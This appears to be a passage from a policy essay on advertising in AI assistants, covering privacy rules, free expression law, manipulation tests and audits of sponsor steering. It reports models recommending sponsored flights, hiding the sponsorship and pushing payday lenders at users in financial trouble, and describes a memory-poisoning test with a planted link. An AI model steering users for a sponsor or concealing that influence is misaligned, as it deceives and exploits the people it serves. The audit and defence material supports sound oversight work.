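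OpenAI says that advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as total views and clicks. That describes the reports, but a click also brings an individual user to the company's website, where the company can learn more. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes a reference code that OpenAI adds to the web address, and advertisers can add their own tracking labels. If the company writes one set of ads for "people who sleep badly" and gives it a separate label, it can guess what the visitor was discussing. The guess may be wrong, since OpenAI matches such hints loosely, but once the visitor enters a name and address to order a mattress, the company can link the guess to a named customer.

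Finally, the company tells OpenAI about the purchase through a pixel, a small piece of OpenAI's code on the company's website. The pixel stores the reference code in a cookie and reports the sale. If the reference code is missing, the pixel can take the email address that the customer typed into the order form and send a hash of it, a string of characters that is always the same for the same address. A hash is hard to turn back into an unknown address, but OpenAI has its account holders' email addresses, so it can compute their hashes and look for a match. OpenAI turned on this use of email addresses by default for new pixels and said it would do the same for existing ones on 17 August 2026 unless advertisers opted out.

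In this example, OpenAI keeps its promise not to share chats with advertisers, so the advertiser never sees the message about the user's heart. But OpenAI may hold that message, the memory, and records of the user's response to the ad and the purchase. The promise doesn't limit what OpenAI can learn by combining this information.

### Different rules in different countries

In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that ChatGPT chose ads based on the current conversation and that its memory of earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". The article doesn't specify a region. Its description fits OpenAI's terms for Europe, where ads were just starting, but not the United States, where OpenAI has used past chats to match ads since the test began in February.

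| Where and how someone uses ChatGPT | What OpenAI says it may use to choose ads |
|---|---|
| United States, personalisation on | Current chat, past chats, memory, earlier responses to ads, general location and language |
| United States, personalisation off | Current chat, general location and language |
| European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland | Current chat, general location, time of day and device type |
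| United Kingdom, without consent | The same limited information as in the EEA |
| United Kingdom, with consent | Also past chats, memory, ad history and data from advertisers |
| Temporary Chat, or the Plus and Pro plans | No ads |

OpenAI says personalised ads are "not initially available" in the EEA (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland, and it advises advertisers to avoid custom audiences in those countries for now. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) already describes how personalised ads would work with consent, so the restriction may be temporary. In the US, OpenAI's help page explains how to turn personalisation off, and its screenshot shows the switches on, so a user who never opens the settings probably gets personalised ads.

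OpenAI also shares some data to advertise itself on other companies' sites. Its marketing partners receive identifiers that they can match to their own users' accounts, plus facts such as whether a person signed up for the free plan, but they don't receive chats. OpenAI acknowledges that some US state laws class this as targeted advertising. Users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy", but someone who has only adjusted the settings for ads inside ChatGPT could easily overlook this sharing.

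Meta, by contrast, already had a very large advertising business built on personal profiles. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to personalise content and ads. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* confirms that the updated policy covers users' prompts. Meta said at the time that it would not use topics such as health, religion or politics from these chats to show ads. It initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea.

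According to Fortune, a Meta privacy manager told reporters that people already assumed their chats were used to target ads, and that the company wanted to be "super transparent" before it began. Advance notice is better than none, but if people did assume this, it is odd that they confided so much. Those who didn't assume it had been talking to Meta's AI for two years without being told. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) was among 36 groups that asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop the plan, objecting that Meta had offered no opt-in. The groups relied partly on an existing FTC order that forbids Meta to misrepresent how it protects users' information. Meta's change took effect as planned.

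OpenAI's terms protect the user with the sleep problem more than Meta's do in two ways. The user can switch off the use of past chats, and the ads based on those chats appear inside ChatGPT. A conversation with Meta's AI can affect what the same person sees on Instagram, where they may not realize that a chat was the reason.

### Consent, profiling and sensitive data

Most of the difference between countries comes from data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads in Europe. As Digiday explains, consent requires a clear affirmative action, and the user can withdraw it at any time. For generic ads and for measuring results, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", which means it judges its own reasons strong enough to go ahead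 without asking the user.

Consent works better for a mailing list than for an assistant. A user who agrees to personalised ads in January can't know what they will confide in June, and by then they may have forgotten agreeing. OpenAI's policy refers to "past chats" without limiting these to chats after the user agreed. A reminder when someone first raises a sensitive subject would give them a more informed choice, although users would soon start dismissing frequent reminders without reading them.

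The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, interests or economic situation. An advertising system that records that a user sleeps badly and has money to spend is profiling that user. People have a right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. They can also ask for a copy of their data, which is one way to find out what a provider has inferred about them.

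Health data gets stronger protection. A company generally needs explicit consent or another narrow justification to process it, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can extend to data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. A mattress order probably reveals no such trait, but repeated purchases of a heart-rate monitor and low-salt meals might. Awkwardly, a system can keep ads out of health conversations only by classifying chats as being about health. That seems acceptable if the provider uses the classification to block the ad and then discards it.

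A user's consent also does little to protect people who aren't in the conversation. If a daughter asks an assistant about her father's heart trouble, he hasn't agreed to share that information. Zhan and colleagues saw participants reveal details about friends and relatives. Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's policy covers what others tell Meta's AI about a user.

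### Ads without a profile

One argument for advertising in chat is that it needs less personal data than ads that follow people across the web. A company can show a mattress ad under a question about mattresses without knowing what the user read last week or where they shop. This is a real advantage, and the version of ChatGPT's ads now running in the EEA comes fairly close to working this way.

The comparison is less favourable once the conversation counts as personal data. An ad matched to a web page about mattresses relies on little beyond the fact that someone opened the page, which is the same for every reader, whereas a chat about mattresses may include the user's weight, budget, back pain and divorce. Details from earlier chats can also affect the ad indirectly, if ChatGPT remembers a sleep problem and mentions it in the current chat. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" as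 an ad signal only when personalisation is on, which suggests that it ignores them otherwise.

Contextual ads can also involve tracking after the click. The reference code, the pixel and the hashed email address work the same way whether the system chose the ad from one question or from a year of chats. A provider could keep the privacy advantage of contextual ads by counting clicks but not purchases, though advertisers would then know less about what they were paying for.

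Giving assistants less personal data wouldn't necessarily reduce steering. The assistants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment steered readers using only a single conversation. OpenAI tells advertisers that they can reach people "while they are actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions", and reaching them at that moment is valuable even without a profile. A strict privacy rule could therefore leave most of an assistant's commercial influence intact. It would still limit the harm from leaks, unwanted inferences and ads that reveal a private worry to anyone who sees the screen.

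### A checklist for judging a product

Six questions cover most of what a user or buyer needs to know about an assistant. The answers below are for ChatGPT and come from OpenAI's policies and help pages.

| Question | ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| What does it collect? | Messages, files, data from connected services, device details, general location, responses to ads, and sometimes purchases that advertisers report |
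| How long does it keep the data? | Chats stay until the user deletes them, and removal then takes up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal, safety and security reasons |
| What does it infer? | Age, and topics for matching ads, which users can view |
| Who else receives data? | Service providers and, in the US, some marketing partners; advertisers get aggregate reports and whatever a click reveals |
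| What happens if the user changes nothing? | Apparently personalised ads in the US; generic ads in the EEA |
| Does deletion also remove what it inferred? | One control clears ad history and topics but leaves the chats, and users delete memories separately |

Someone who regrets mentioning their heart to ChatGPT has to delete the chat, any memory of it and their ads data. If they clear only the ads data and leave personalisation on, the system could presumably infer the same ad topics again from their remaining chats. OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a chat also removes the ad topics that came from it. If the user had allowed training, OpenAI can keep text it has already separated from their account. Deleting data in ChatGPT also doesn't affect the mattress company's customer records.

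An outside tester can partly check whether deleting a chat also deletes what was inferred from it. They could set up two similar accounts, mention an unusual interest such as beekeeping in one, and wait for it to appear in that account's list of ad topics. They would then delete the chat and any related memory, wait 30 days, and ask the same general questions about gifts and hobbies from both accounts. If beekeeping is still on the list, or only the account that mentioned it keeps getting ads for hives, the deletion did not remove the inference.

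## Judging the cost to freedom of expression

Freedom of expression covers more than the freedom to publish. It also covers what people can find out and how they make up their minds, and an assistant that steers its users can affect both. For example, even an assistant that knows nothing about its user can leave a newspaper out of its answer, though the newspaper can still print what it likes.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive information and ideas, as well as the freedom to express them. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. A government may restrict expression only by law, for a recognised aim such as public safety, and only as far as a democratic society needs.

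The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which a media policy committee adopted in December 2025, applies Article 10 to systems such as AI assistants. In a footnote, the committee quotes a legal encyclopedia's view that governments may never limit the freedom to hold an opinion. It is therefore important to define interference narrowly, because if every influence on opinion counted, election posters would violate a right that has no exceptions.

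The Convention binds governments, not companies, so someone ChatGPT had steered could not take OpenAI to the European Court of Human Rights. They would have to argue that their own government had failed to protect them, which is possible because Article 10 can require governments to act even in disputes between private parties.

### Opinions, publishers and a shared public

The most direct harm is to the user's ability to form an opinion. In the experiments on writing tools, biased suggestions shifted people's views even after a warning, and most people denied being influenced. They could still write whatever they wanted, but someone else had chosen which arguments came to mind first. Still, everybody gets opinions partly from parents, teachers and newspapers, so a shift in opinion doesn't by itself show that anyone has violated a right, and how the influence works matters more.

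A second harm is to publishers and speakers who become invisible. Courthouse News covered a case against Google before the EU's Court of Justice in which publishers warned that if chatbots answer questions with material from news articles, readers may never visit the source, and the publisher loses advertising and subscription income. Some of this loss is not caused by steering. In an invented example, a search page about a strike sends 300 readers to ten newspapers, 30 to each. If an assistant instead summarises the story and cites three of the papers, 60 people click through, 20 to each.

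The fall from 300 visits to 60 comes from the format, since most readers got what they needed from the summary. If the 60 visits had been spread evenly, each paper would have had six, so the choice of sources moved 42 visits from the seven uncited papers to the three cited ones. Only those 42 visits could result from steering, and only if someone's interest guided the choice, for example because the three papers had licensing deals. The Council of Europe committee complains that such deals are often opaque and favour big publishers in big markets. It also worries that when an assistant attributes its own mistake to a newspaper, it makes the mistake more believable and damages the paper's reputation.

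Third, the public may stop seeing the same information. The committee calls this an "audience of one", meaning that each person gets an answer nobody else sees. Suppose two neighbours ask about a plan to borrow money for a new school. One hears mostly about taxes and the other mostly about class sizes, and neither knows that the other got a different answer. Misleading claims also become harder to rebut. A politician can reply to a misleading television advert because supporters and journalists have seen it too, but if an assistant makes the claim in a private answer, she may not know that anyone has heard it.

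The committee cites no study showing that this is happening, and it also warns of nearly the opposite. It cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which people who used AI to think up products had better ideas individually, but the ideas were 41% less varied across the group. Assistants could do both, drawing on the same few sources for everyone while changing the emphasis for each user. A bias reaches more people if answers are mostly uniform, but auditors can find it more easily, since test accounts will miss a good deal if answers are mostly personalized. Berinsky, Podimata and Stewart's project on the answers voters get may help show whether uniform or personalized answers are more common.

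### The Guidance Note

The committee divides the making of an assistant into three technical layers. At the foundation layer, developers train the basic model on large amounts of data, in which English is over-represented. At the tool layer, they train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and they add filters. This preference training introduces sycophancy, because people tend to prefer agreement. At the product layer, the company adds web search, memory, suggested questions and the ability to carry out tasks.

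The layers help in working out who could fix a problem. A business that builds a shopping assistant on somebody else's model can change its own prompt and sources, but it can't retrain the model. Problems can also add up, for example when a model trained to please people also has a memory of what pleases a particular user. The committee thinks the product layer is especially hard for outsiders, including regulators and auditors, to observe.

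The committee then identifies six areas in which generative AI affects expression. The examples here are illustrations, not cases from the Note.

| Area | What the committee expects or fears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expression and access | People can find, understand and share ideas more easily | A tenant gets a court ruling explained in plain words |
| Diversity and standardisation | People's writing and ideas become more alike | Hundreds of letters to a politician make the same three arguments |
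| Integrity and attribution | Invented facts, missing credit and impersonation | An answer credits a claim to a newspaper that never made it |
| Agency and opinion formation | Persuasive design changes views without people noticing | A writing tool suggests arguments for only one side |
| Media pluralism | Assistants come between the media and their readers | A local paper disappears from answers about its own town |
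| Market dynamics | A few companies control models, products and user data | One owner's preferences affect dozens of products |

Steering can involve any of these areas, but the fourth and fifth matter most. On opinion formation, the committee distinguishes hidden persuasion from personalised persuasion. Hidden or "latent" persuasion comes from the design of the product. The suggestions, agreeable tone or choice of words favour one view, and the user adopts it without realising, even though nobody has openly argued for it. Personalised persuasion uses what the system knows about the user, such as from past chats, or a relationship built up over months.

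Personalisation can change an answer even when nobody is trying to persuade the user. The committee cites a study of a chatbot that remembered users' names. When asked for "5 simple projects for ECE", it was likely to suggest early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William. No company gains from this, and it is better described as biased error than steering. But neither user would have reason to suspect that their name had affected the answer.

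The committee's case is stronger for hidden persuasion than for personalised persuasion. The committee treats both as well documented, but the large political experiment published the same month found that using personal details added very little to persuasion.

The committee makes two points about media pluralism, which means that the public can choose among many independent outlets and viewpoints. Assistants could make news organisations poorer, and the companies behind assistants could promote their owners' opinions. The Note presents the second only as a possibility, though Grok's searches for Elon Musk's posts show how it might happen. A later study, the Council of Europe's *Generative AI and democracy* (2026), argues that making the technology safe is not enough, because its effects also depend on who controls the infrastructure. This seems right for pluralism, since ten assistants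 with different names add little variety if they all run on one company's model and search index.

The Note is not binding. It also leaves privacy outside its scope, with only a request that governments give privacy and other rights special consideration when they apply it. This gap is significant because memory and profiling make personalised persuasion possible. In April 2026 the Note went to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, where the ministers' deputies "took note" of it, which is weaker than adopting it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026). On the same day they adopted a recommendation on online safety, but it deals with platforms that host users' own posts, so most private conversations with an assistant probably fall outside it. The media committee has since begun work on a recommendation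 about pluralism, and its members want the text to cover AI-generated content, according to a later Council of Europe meeting report.

The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on generative AI when the committee wrote the Note, and it still seems not to have done so. The court's *Article 10* page lists important new judgments on expression up to 5 November 2026, and none concerns generative AI. However, the list is selective. It omits a January 2026 judgment about Russia's restrictions on social media, so it could also omit a minor decision on AI.

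It is also unsettled whether Article 10 protects AI-assisted text as fully as a person's own words. The committee suggests looking at how much a person directed the system, how and why the developers designed it, what the text conveys, and how closely the text reflects what the user meant. By those criteria, a letter that someone dictates and an assistant tidies up has a strong claim to protection, while a thousand comments that an AI agent posts by itself have a weak one.

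### Telling persuasion from manipulation

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) asked governments to hold public debates on where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins. It offered three possible signs of manipulation: people are not conscious of the influence, it exploits their vulnerabilities or mental biases, or it undermines their independence in making a decision. These can be turned into questions about an assistant's answer:

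- Can the user tell that someone is trying to influence them, and who it is?
- Does the answer give reasons the user can weigh, or does it take advantage of a weakness such as debt, loneliness or fear?
- Can the user still see the alternatives and choose one of them?

A clear "no" to the first or third question, or clear exploitation of a weakness, is good evidence of manipulation. The second question needs some tolerance, because nearly all advertising exploits some mental bias. For example, few people would say that putting a product at the top of a list violates their freedom of opinion, though it exploits such a bias. When the answers are unclear, it helps to ask whether the influence would still work if the user knew all about it.

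A labelled mattress ad under an answer about mattresses is permissible persuasion, as long as people notice the label. It names the advertiser and makes an ordinary sales pitch, and the answer above it still lists other mattresses. However, many participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment said they hadn't noticed the labelling. Even a label that people notice would not excuse showing a payday loan ad to someone who has just told the assistant that they can't pay the rent, because the seller is using that person's desperation, even though the person knows who is selling.

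Suppose an assistant's owner dislikes trade unions and instructs it to describe every strike mainly in terms of the inconvenience it causes, while presenting the result as a neutral summary. Even if every sentence is true, this is manipulation, because users can't tell that the owner is influencing them and don't see the strikers' reasons. It would stop being manipulation if the owner openly sold the product as an anti-union assistant, much as people buy a newspaper knowing its politics. If the slant came from training and nobody intended it, it would be unfair to call the owner a manipulator, but users would still need the slant corrected.

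The third case is a public-health message. A parent asks about the measles vaccine, and the assistant says that the health service recommends it, explains the risks of the disease and the vaccine, and links to the evidence. This is good persuasion. It would become manipulation if a health ministry secretly arranged for the assistant to leave out known side effects, or to bring up the parent's remembered fear of losing a child. Some people would accept this because more children might get vaccinated. But the test is about the method, which the ministry could also use to help its government win re-election. Parents who discovered the arrangement might also stop believing accurate advice.

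### The free-speech case against regulating answers

Any rule against manipulation gives somebody the power to decide which answers are manipulative, and governments have often abused such powers. In one case on the Strasbourg court's list, Russia fined Google both for leaving criticism of the government on YouTube and for refusing to restore a television channel whose owner was under sanctions for supporting the annexation of Crimea. Doughty Street Chambers' *Russia’s measures to restrict access to social media platforms violate Article 10* reports that in the January 2026 judgment the court ruled against Russia's restrictions on Twitter, Meta and other platforms. A government that controlled assistants' answers could suppress or promote material less visibly, since nobody would see a page go missing.

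American lawyers have developed this argument furthest. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that this protection covers AI output because people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recognised for social media in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

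At a September 2026 panel in Congress, recorded by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold accepted that a language model is not a person and has no rights. But he compared it to Aristotle, who no longer has rights either, though Americans have a right to read him. The government also can't get around press freedom by taxing a newspaper's ink and paper, and Barthold thinks an assistant is a tool of speech in the same sense. He also argued that developers make expressive choices when they pick training data or decide how firmly a model should disagree with its user. Barthold now works for NetChoice, the industry group that brought the Moody case, so he is not a neutral source. But civil-liberties groups with no products to defend reach similar conclusions. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's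 *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) adds that private lawsuits could force developers to remove views that the people suing dislike.

This argument seems right about laws that dictate what an assistant may say on a political subject, but it is weaker against laws that make providers reveal who is influencing the answer. The right to receive information exists so that people can judge ideas for themselves, and a user can't judge a recommendation properly if a hidden payment produced it. A disclosure rule gives that user more information. A government could demand disclosures so long or slanted that they obscure the answer, but a short, factual notice of payment would not do that.

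The argument from editorial control also applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it isn't, and that it is hard to tell which is which. An anti-union slant that the owner chose looks like an editorial decision. It is harder to say whose expression the ECE answers were, because nobody meant to give Jessica and William different projects. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed with much of Barthold's case but pointed out that the First Amendment has never been absolute. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* gives defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as examples of unprotected speech. US law also protects advertising less than political speech, and doesn't protect misleading advertising at all, so lawmakers have more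 room to act against secretly paid recommendations than against a political slant.

American courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, a federal judge held in May 2025 that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the output. But the judge declined at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The judge let claims about defective design go ahead, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* explains, and the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court could review it. OpenAI now faces the same dispute in a case about a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim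 has asked a federal court to reject the company's First Amendment defence.

A ruling about social media may prove more relevant to steering. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies over California's law on personalised feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) summarises the result as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt strongly dislikes the ruling, so its summary may be uncharitable. If other courts agreed and extended the idea to assistants, a state could regulate how an assistant picks sources for a particular user more easily than what it refuses to discuss. However, unlike a social media feed, an assistant also writes the answer, and courts could treat the writing differently.

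### Filters and demands for neutrality

Companies can restrict expression by filtering too much, even without a law. The Council of Europe committee accepts that filters have clear benefits but warns that broad ones can amount to censorship, especially when they run automatically and miss parody, satire or the conventions of a less common language. A filter against political persuasion could easily stop an assistant from explaining why a party wants to raise taxes. Similarly, in the tests with planted pages, the most resistant model also warned users away from genuine software. The committee holds restrictions to the usual standard under Article 10, so they should have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

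Requiring every assistant to be neutral may not be safer than filtering, because somebody has to define neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful, and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into them. That December, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) quotes the order's exception for judgements that the user asked for or can readily see.

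That exception is sensible and matches the distinction between a hidden owner preference and an openly partisan assistant. The order also covers only what the government buys, which makes it much narrower than China's rules on "core socialist values". Its text in the Federal Register (2025) says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A government is entitled to refuse to have a partisan assistant answer questions for a tax office.

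But the order's title names only one kind of bias, and the officials judging neutrality answer to a president with strong views on the subject. Axios (2025) noted that the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, so companies now have to consider the administration's wishes when deciding on content. Vought's memo directs agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to make refusal to correct a violation grounds for termination. A company that sells one model to all its customers might find it simplest to change the answers for everyone. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. An auditor could look for it by asking a provider's model the same political questions before and after the provider wins a federal contract, and comparing the changes with those at a provider without one.

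The memo could also make models more transparent. Agencies may ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy another government, which is more than most auditors see. But these documents go to the agency, and the public may never read them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo as too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. The neutrality principle also covers only ideology, so an assistant could satisfy it completely while secretly favouring one airline when booking officials' flights.

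### What people gain from assistants

Restrictive rules also disadvantage people whom assistants help to take part in public life. The Council of Europe committee puts these benefits first among its six areas. Someone can ask about a complicated law in ordinary words and get an explanation at the right level. Speech-to-text tools help people who can't type, and tools that describe images aloud help people who can't see them. Assistants can also help people write a complaint, a speech or a parody they would have struggled to write alone, and give voters information in a form they will use.

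An assistant can translate a council's website for a new immigrant within seconds, but its answers are often worse in languages with little training data. If a country's rules were expensive to follow and its language had few speakers, a provider might withdraw a feature there rather than adapt it. People who read English could use another service, so those who don't would lose the most.

The people who benefit most from AI assistants may also be the easiest to steer. A blind user who hears one spoken recommendation has to ask for the alternatives, while a sighted user can glance at the links beside an answer. Someone who relies on an assistant's translation of a news story can't easily check it against the original. For people who are listening, the assistant would have to read any "Sponsored" label aloud, preferably before the recommendation.

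## Choosing limits and checking that they work

Reading a "Sponsored" label aloud would help a blind user notice it, but many people who notice a label follow the advice anyway. More than half of the readers in the book experiment chose a sponsored book despite labels and a warning. Labels also cover only paid placement, not an owner's bias or a planted web page. They are cheap and easy to enforce, so regulators should probably still require them, but should not count them as protection until a test shows that they change choices. A provider could test this by showing the same ad to randomly chosen users, with a label for some and without one for others, then comparing how many in each group choose the product.

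Keeping ads away from the model that writes the answer is a stronger limit. In the Mount Sinai study, even a labelled drug ad in the model's input changed its recommendations, whereas a model that never receives the ad can't react to it. To check the separation OpenAI describes, an outsider would need the company to switch ads off for a random share of free users and provide anonymised answers from both groups. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

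answers per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of answers that recommend the advertised product, and d is the smallest difference worth finding. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, the tester needs 16 × 0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,100 answers per group, and more if many of the answers are to the same question. This comparison would not show whether the model had learned in training to write answers that sell, because the same model would write both groups of answers. To find that out, the tester would have to see the training rewards or compare the model with an earlier version.

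### A sentence that users can add

Users in the flight-booking tests could protect themselves by adding a one-sentence request to their message. Maier and colleagues wrote four such requests, none longer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and tested each one 100 times on each of twelve models. The system prompt still asked the model to favour the sponsoring airlines.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Same, two older OpenAI models |
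|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not the booking site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

With the table request, nine of the twelve models never recommended the sponsored flight, and two did so once in 100 trials. IBM's small granite-4.0-micro still did so eight times. In 1,000 paired trials on the open-weight models, the request removed a sponsored recommendation 465 times and introduced one six times. The result hardly depended on which of three models judged the replies, even though the three judges' estimates of how often the models recommended the sponsor without the request ranged from 47% to 71%.

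However, the request for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much, so a model that followed the instruction could hardly recommend it. The request to ignore sponsorship instructions is a cleaner test because it doesn't mention price, and it worked nearly as well. Asking for an independent adviser was much less effective. Two models apparently treated it as role play and kept recommending the sponsored flight in more than 40% of trials.

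Maier and colleagues emphasise that the user's sentence requesting a table worked better than an instruction from the company. On GPT-4o, a system prompt telling the model to consider only the customer cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the table request cut them to zero. The comparison is a little unfair to companies, since a booking site could put the table request in its own system prompt. That would probably be the best use of the finding, because every customer would then get the table.

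The sentence protects few people because users must know to add it. If 5% of customers did, the share of all customers who get a sponsored recommendation from the open-weight models would fall only from 46.9% to 44.6% (0.95 × 46.9 + 0.05 × 1.0). Those 5% would probably have compared prices anyway. Maier and colleagues want schools to teach the technique, which would be cheap, and expect comparison sites to limit how much extra a sponsor can charge. Comparison sites do help with flights and savings rates, but many earn commission too.

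Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When a user in financial trouble asked for help, the open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies. The researchers argue that such a person is in no position to shop around, so neither education nor comparison sites would help, leaving safety training as the only remedy. This is plausible, since a table comparing three payday lenders wouldn't help someone who needed free debt advice. But they tested the four requests only on flights, so nobody knows how well they would work for payday loans.

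The payday figure is also slightly too high because the software searched for lenders' names and certain phrases, so it counted replies that warned against the loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that the overcount was below 2%. A sample of 30 can't rule out an overcount of 10%, even if it contains no warnings, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion.

### Ratings beside the sources

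Source ratings are meant to help users spot planted pages and propaganda. NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May 2026 that its browser extension would display trust scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If an answer cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, the user sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution". Neither assistant has the scores built in. Users have to install the extension and pay for it, so it mostly reaches people who are already wary.

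Ratings don't help when an assistant uses a page without citing it, or when the slant is in the wording. A new site can also influence readers before anyone rates it. According to Novaknown, The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, and on 7 August the Juneau Independent reported on the partisan publications aimed at Alaska's Senate race. Chatbots could have cited the site for about ten weeks before that report appeared.

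The best evidence on whether such scores change behaviour is discouraging. In a field experiment published in Science Advances in 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned people to install an earlier version of NewsGuard's extension. On average, it did not measurably improve the quality of the news they read or reduce their false beliefs, although the heaviest readers of unreliable sites moved to somewhat better ones. That version rated links in search results and social media, so repeating the experiment inside ChatGPT might give a different result. The new experiment should count how often people accept steered answers with and without the scores.

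Organizations that rate sources also need to be checked. NewsGuard's journalists score publishers on nine published criteria, but the company now also runs a news chatbot that uses only sources it rates as generally reliable, about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 it has rated. NewsGuard therefore competes with the assistants it audits, and its scores determine which publishers its own product can use. Anyone auditing a comparison site would want to know about a similar arrangement, though this isn't evidence that NewsGuard's scores are dishonest.

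Governments can pressure a rater too. In the United States, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025. NewsGuard went to court and accused the agency of trying to chill its journalism, and the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC denied that it was retaliating. NewsGuard also objects to an FTC order that approved an advertising merger and effectively stops Omnicom, one of the industry's largest companies, from using NewsGuard's services.

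MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that NewsGuard appealed in June after a court refused to block the FTC's investigation. NewsGuard says the FTC acted because it believed NewsGuard rates conservative sites unfairly. The appeals judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

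Several competing raters would make commercial interests and political pressure less dangerous. Outsiders could also test the scores. They might take 200 articles from high-rated and low-rated sites, remove the publishers' names, and have fact-checkers with different politics count the errors. If low-rated conservative sites made no more errors than high-rated liberal ones, NewsGuard's critics would have a good case.

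### Prompts and memories that people can inspect

Writing steering into a system prompt is riskier for a provider that has to publish the prompt. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after Grok's posts about South Africa. This didn't prevent Grok from praising Hitler two months later, but it let outsiders quickly find the likely cause, an instruction about politically incorrect claims.

Published system prompts don't show how a model was trained, and banks and shops seldom publish their assistants' prompts. The published prompt may also differ from the one in use. To check, a tester can send the same questions to the app and directly to the model with the published prompt, then compare the answers. Different answers don't prove deception, because other settings could also differ, but they are a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

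The main defence against planted preferences is a memory list that users can read and erase. It works only if the list is complete and somebody reads it. To test it, an auditor can click a harmless "summarise" link that tells the assistant to remember an invented company as a trusted source. The auditor then checks whether the assistant stored the instruction, whether the list shows it, and whether deleting the entry removes the company from later answers. A safer design would ask permission before storing anything that came from a link rather than from the user's typing.

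The Council of Europe committee also wants people to be able to download their history and move it to another service, since they may otherwise stay with an assistant because it remembers them. This would make it easier to leave a provider that steers its users. It would also carry any planted preference to the new service, so the new assistant should show people what they are importing.

### Testing models before release

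Providers can train models not to manipulate people and test whether the training worked. The tests they have described publicly deal mostly with politics. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts, some neutral and some heavily loaded, on 100 political topics. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That November, Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it helps both equally well. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities its safety framework tracks.

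OpenAI's 0.01% figure for political bias is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. The political tests also wouldn't catch an assistant that quietly favours Bank B.

A provider could test for that with the flight-booking set-up, by giving the model a sponsor with a worse product and counting how often the model recommends the product and how often it hides the sponsorship. The provider needs to count both, since Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsor's product comparatively rarely but hid the sponsorship very often.

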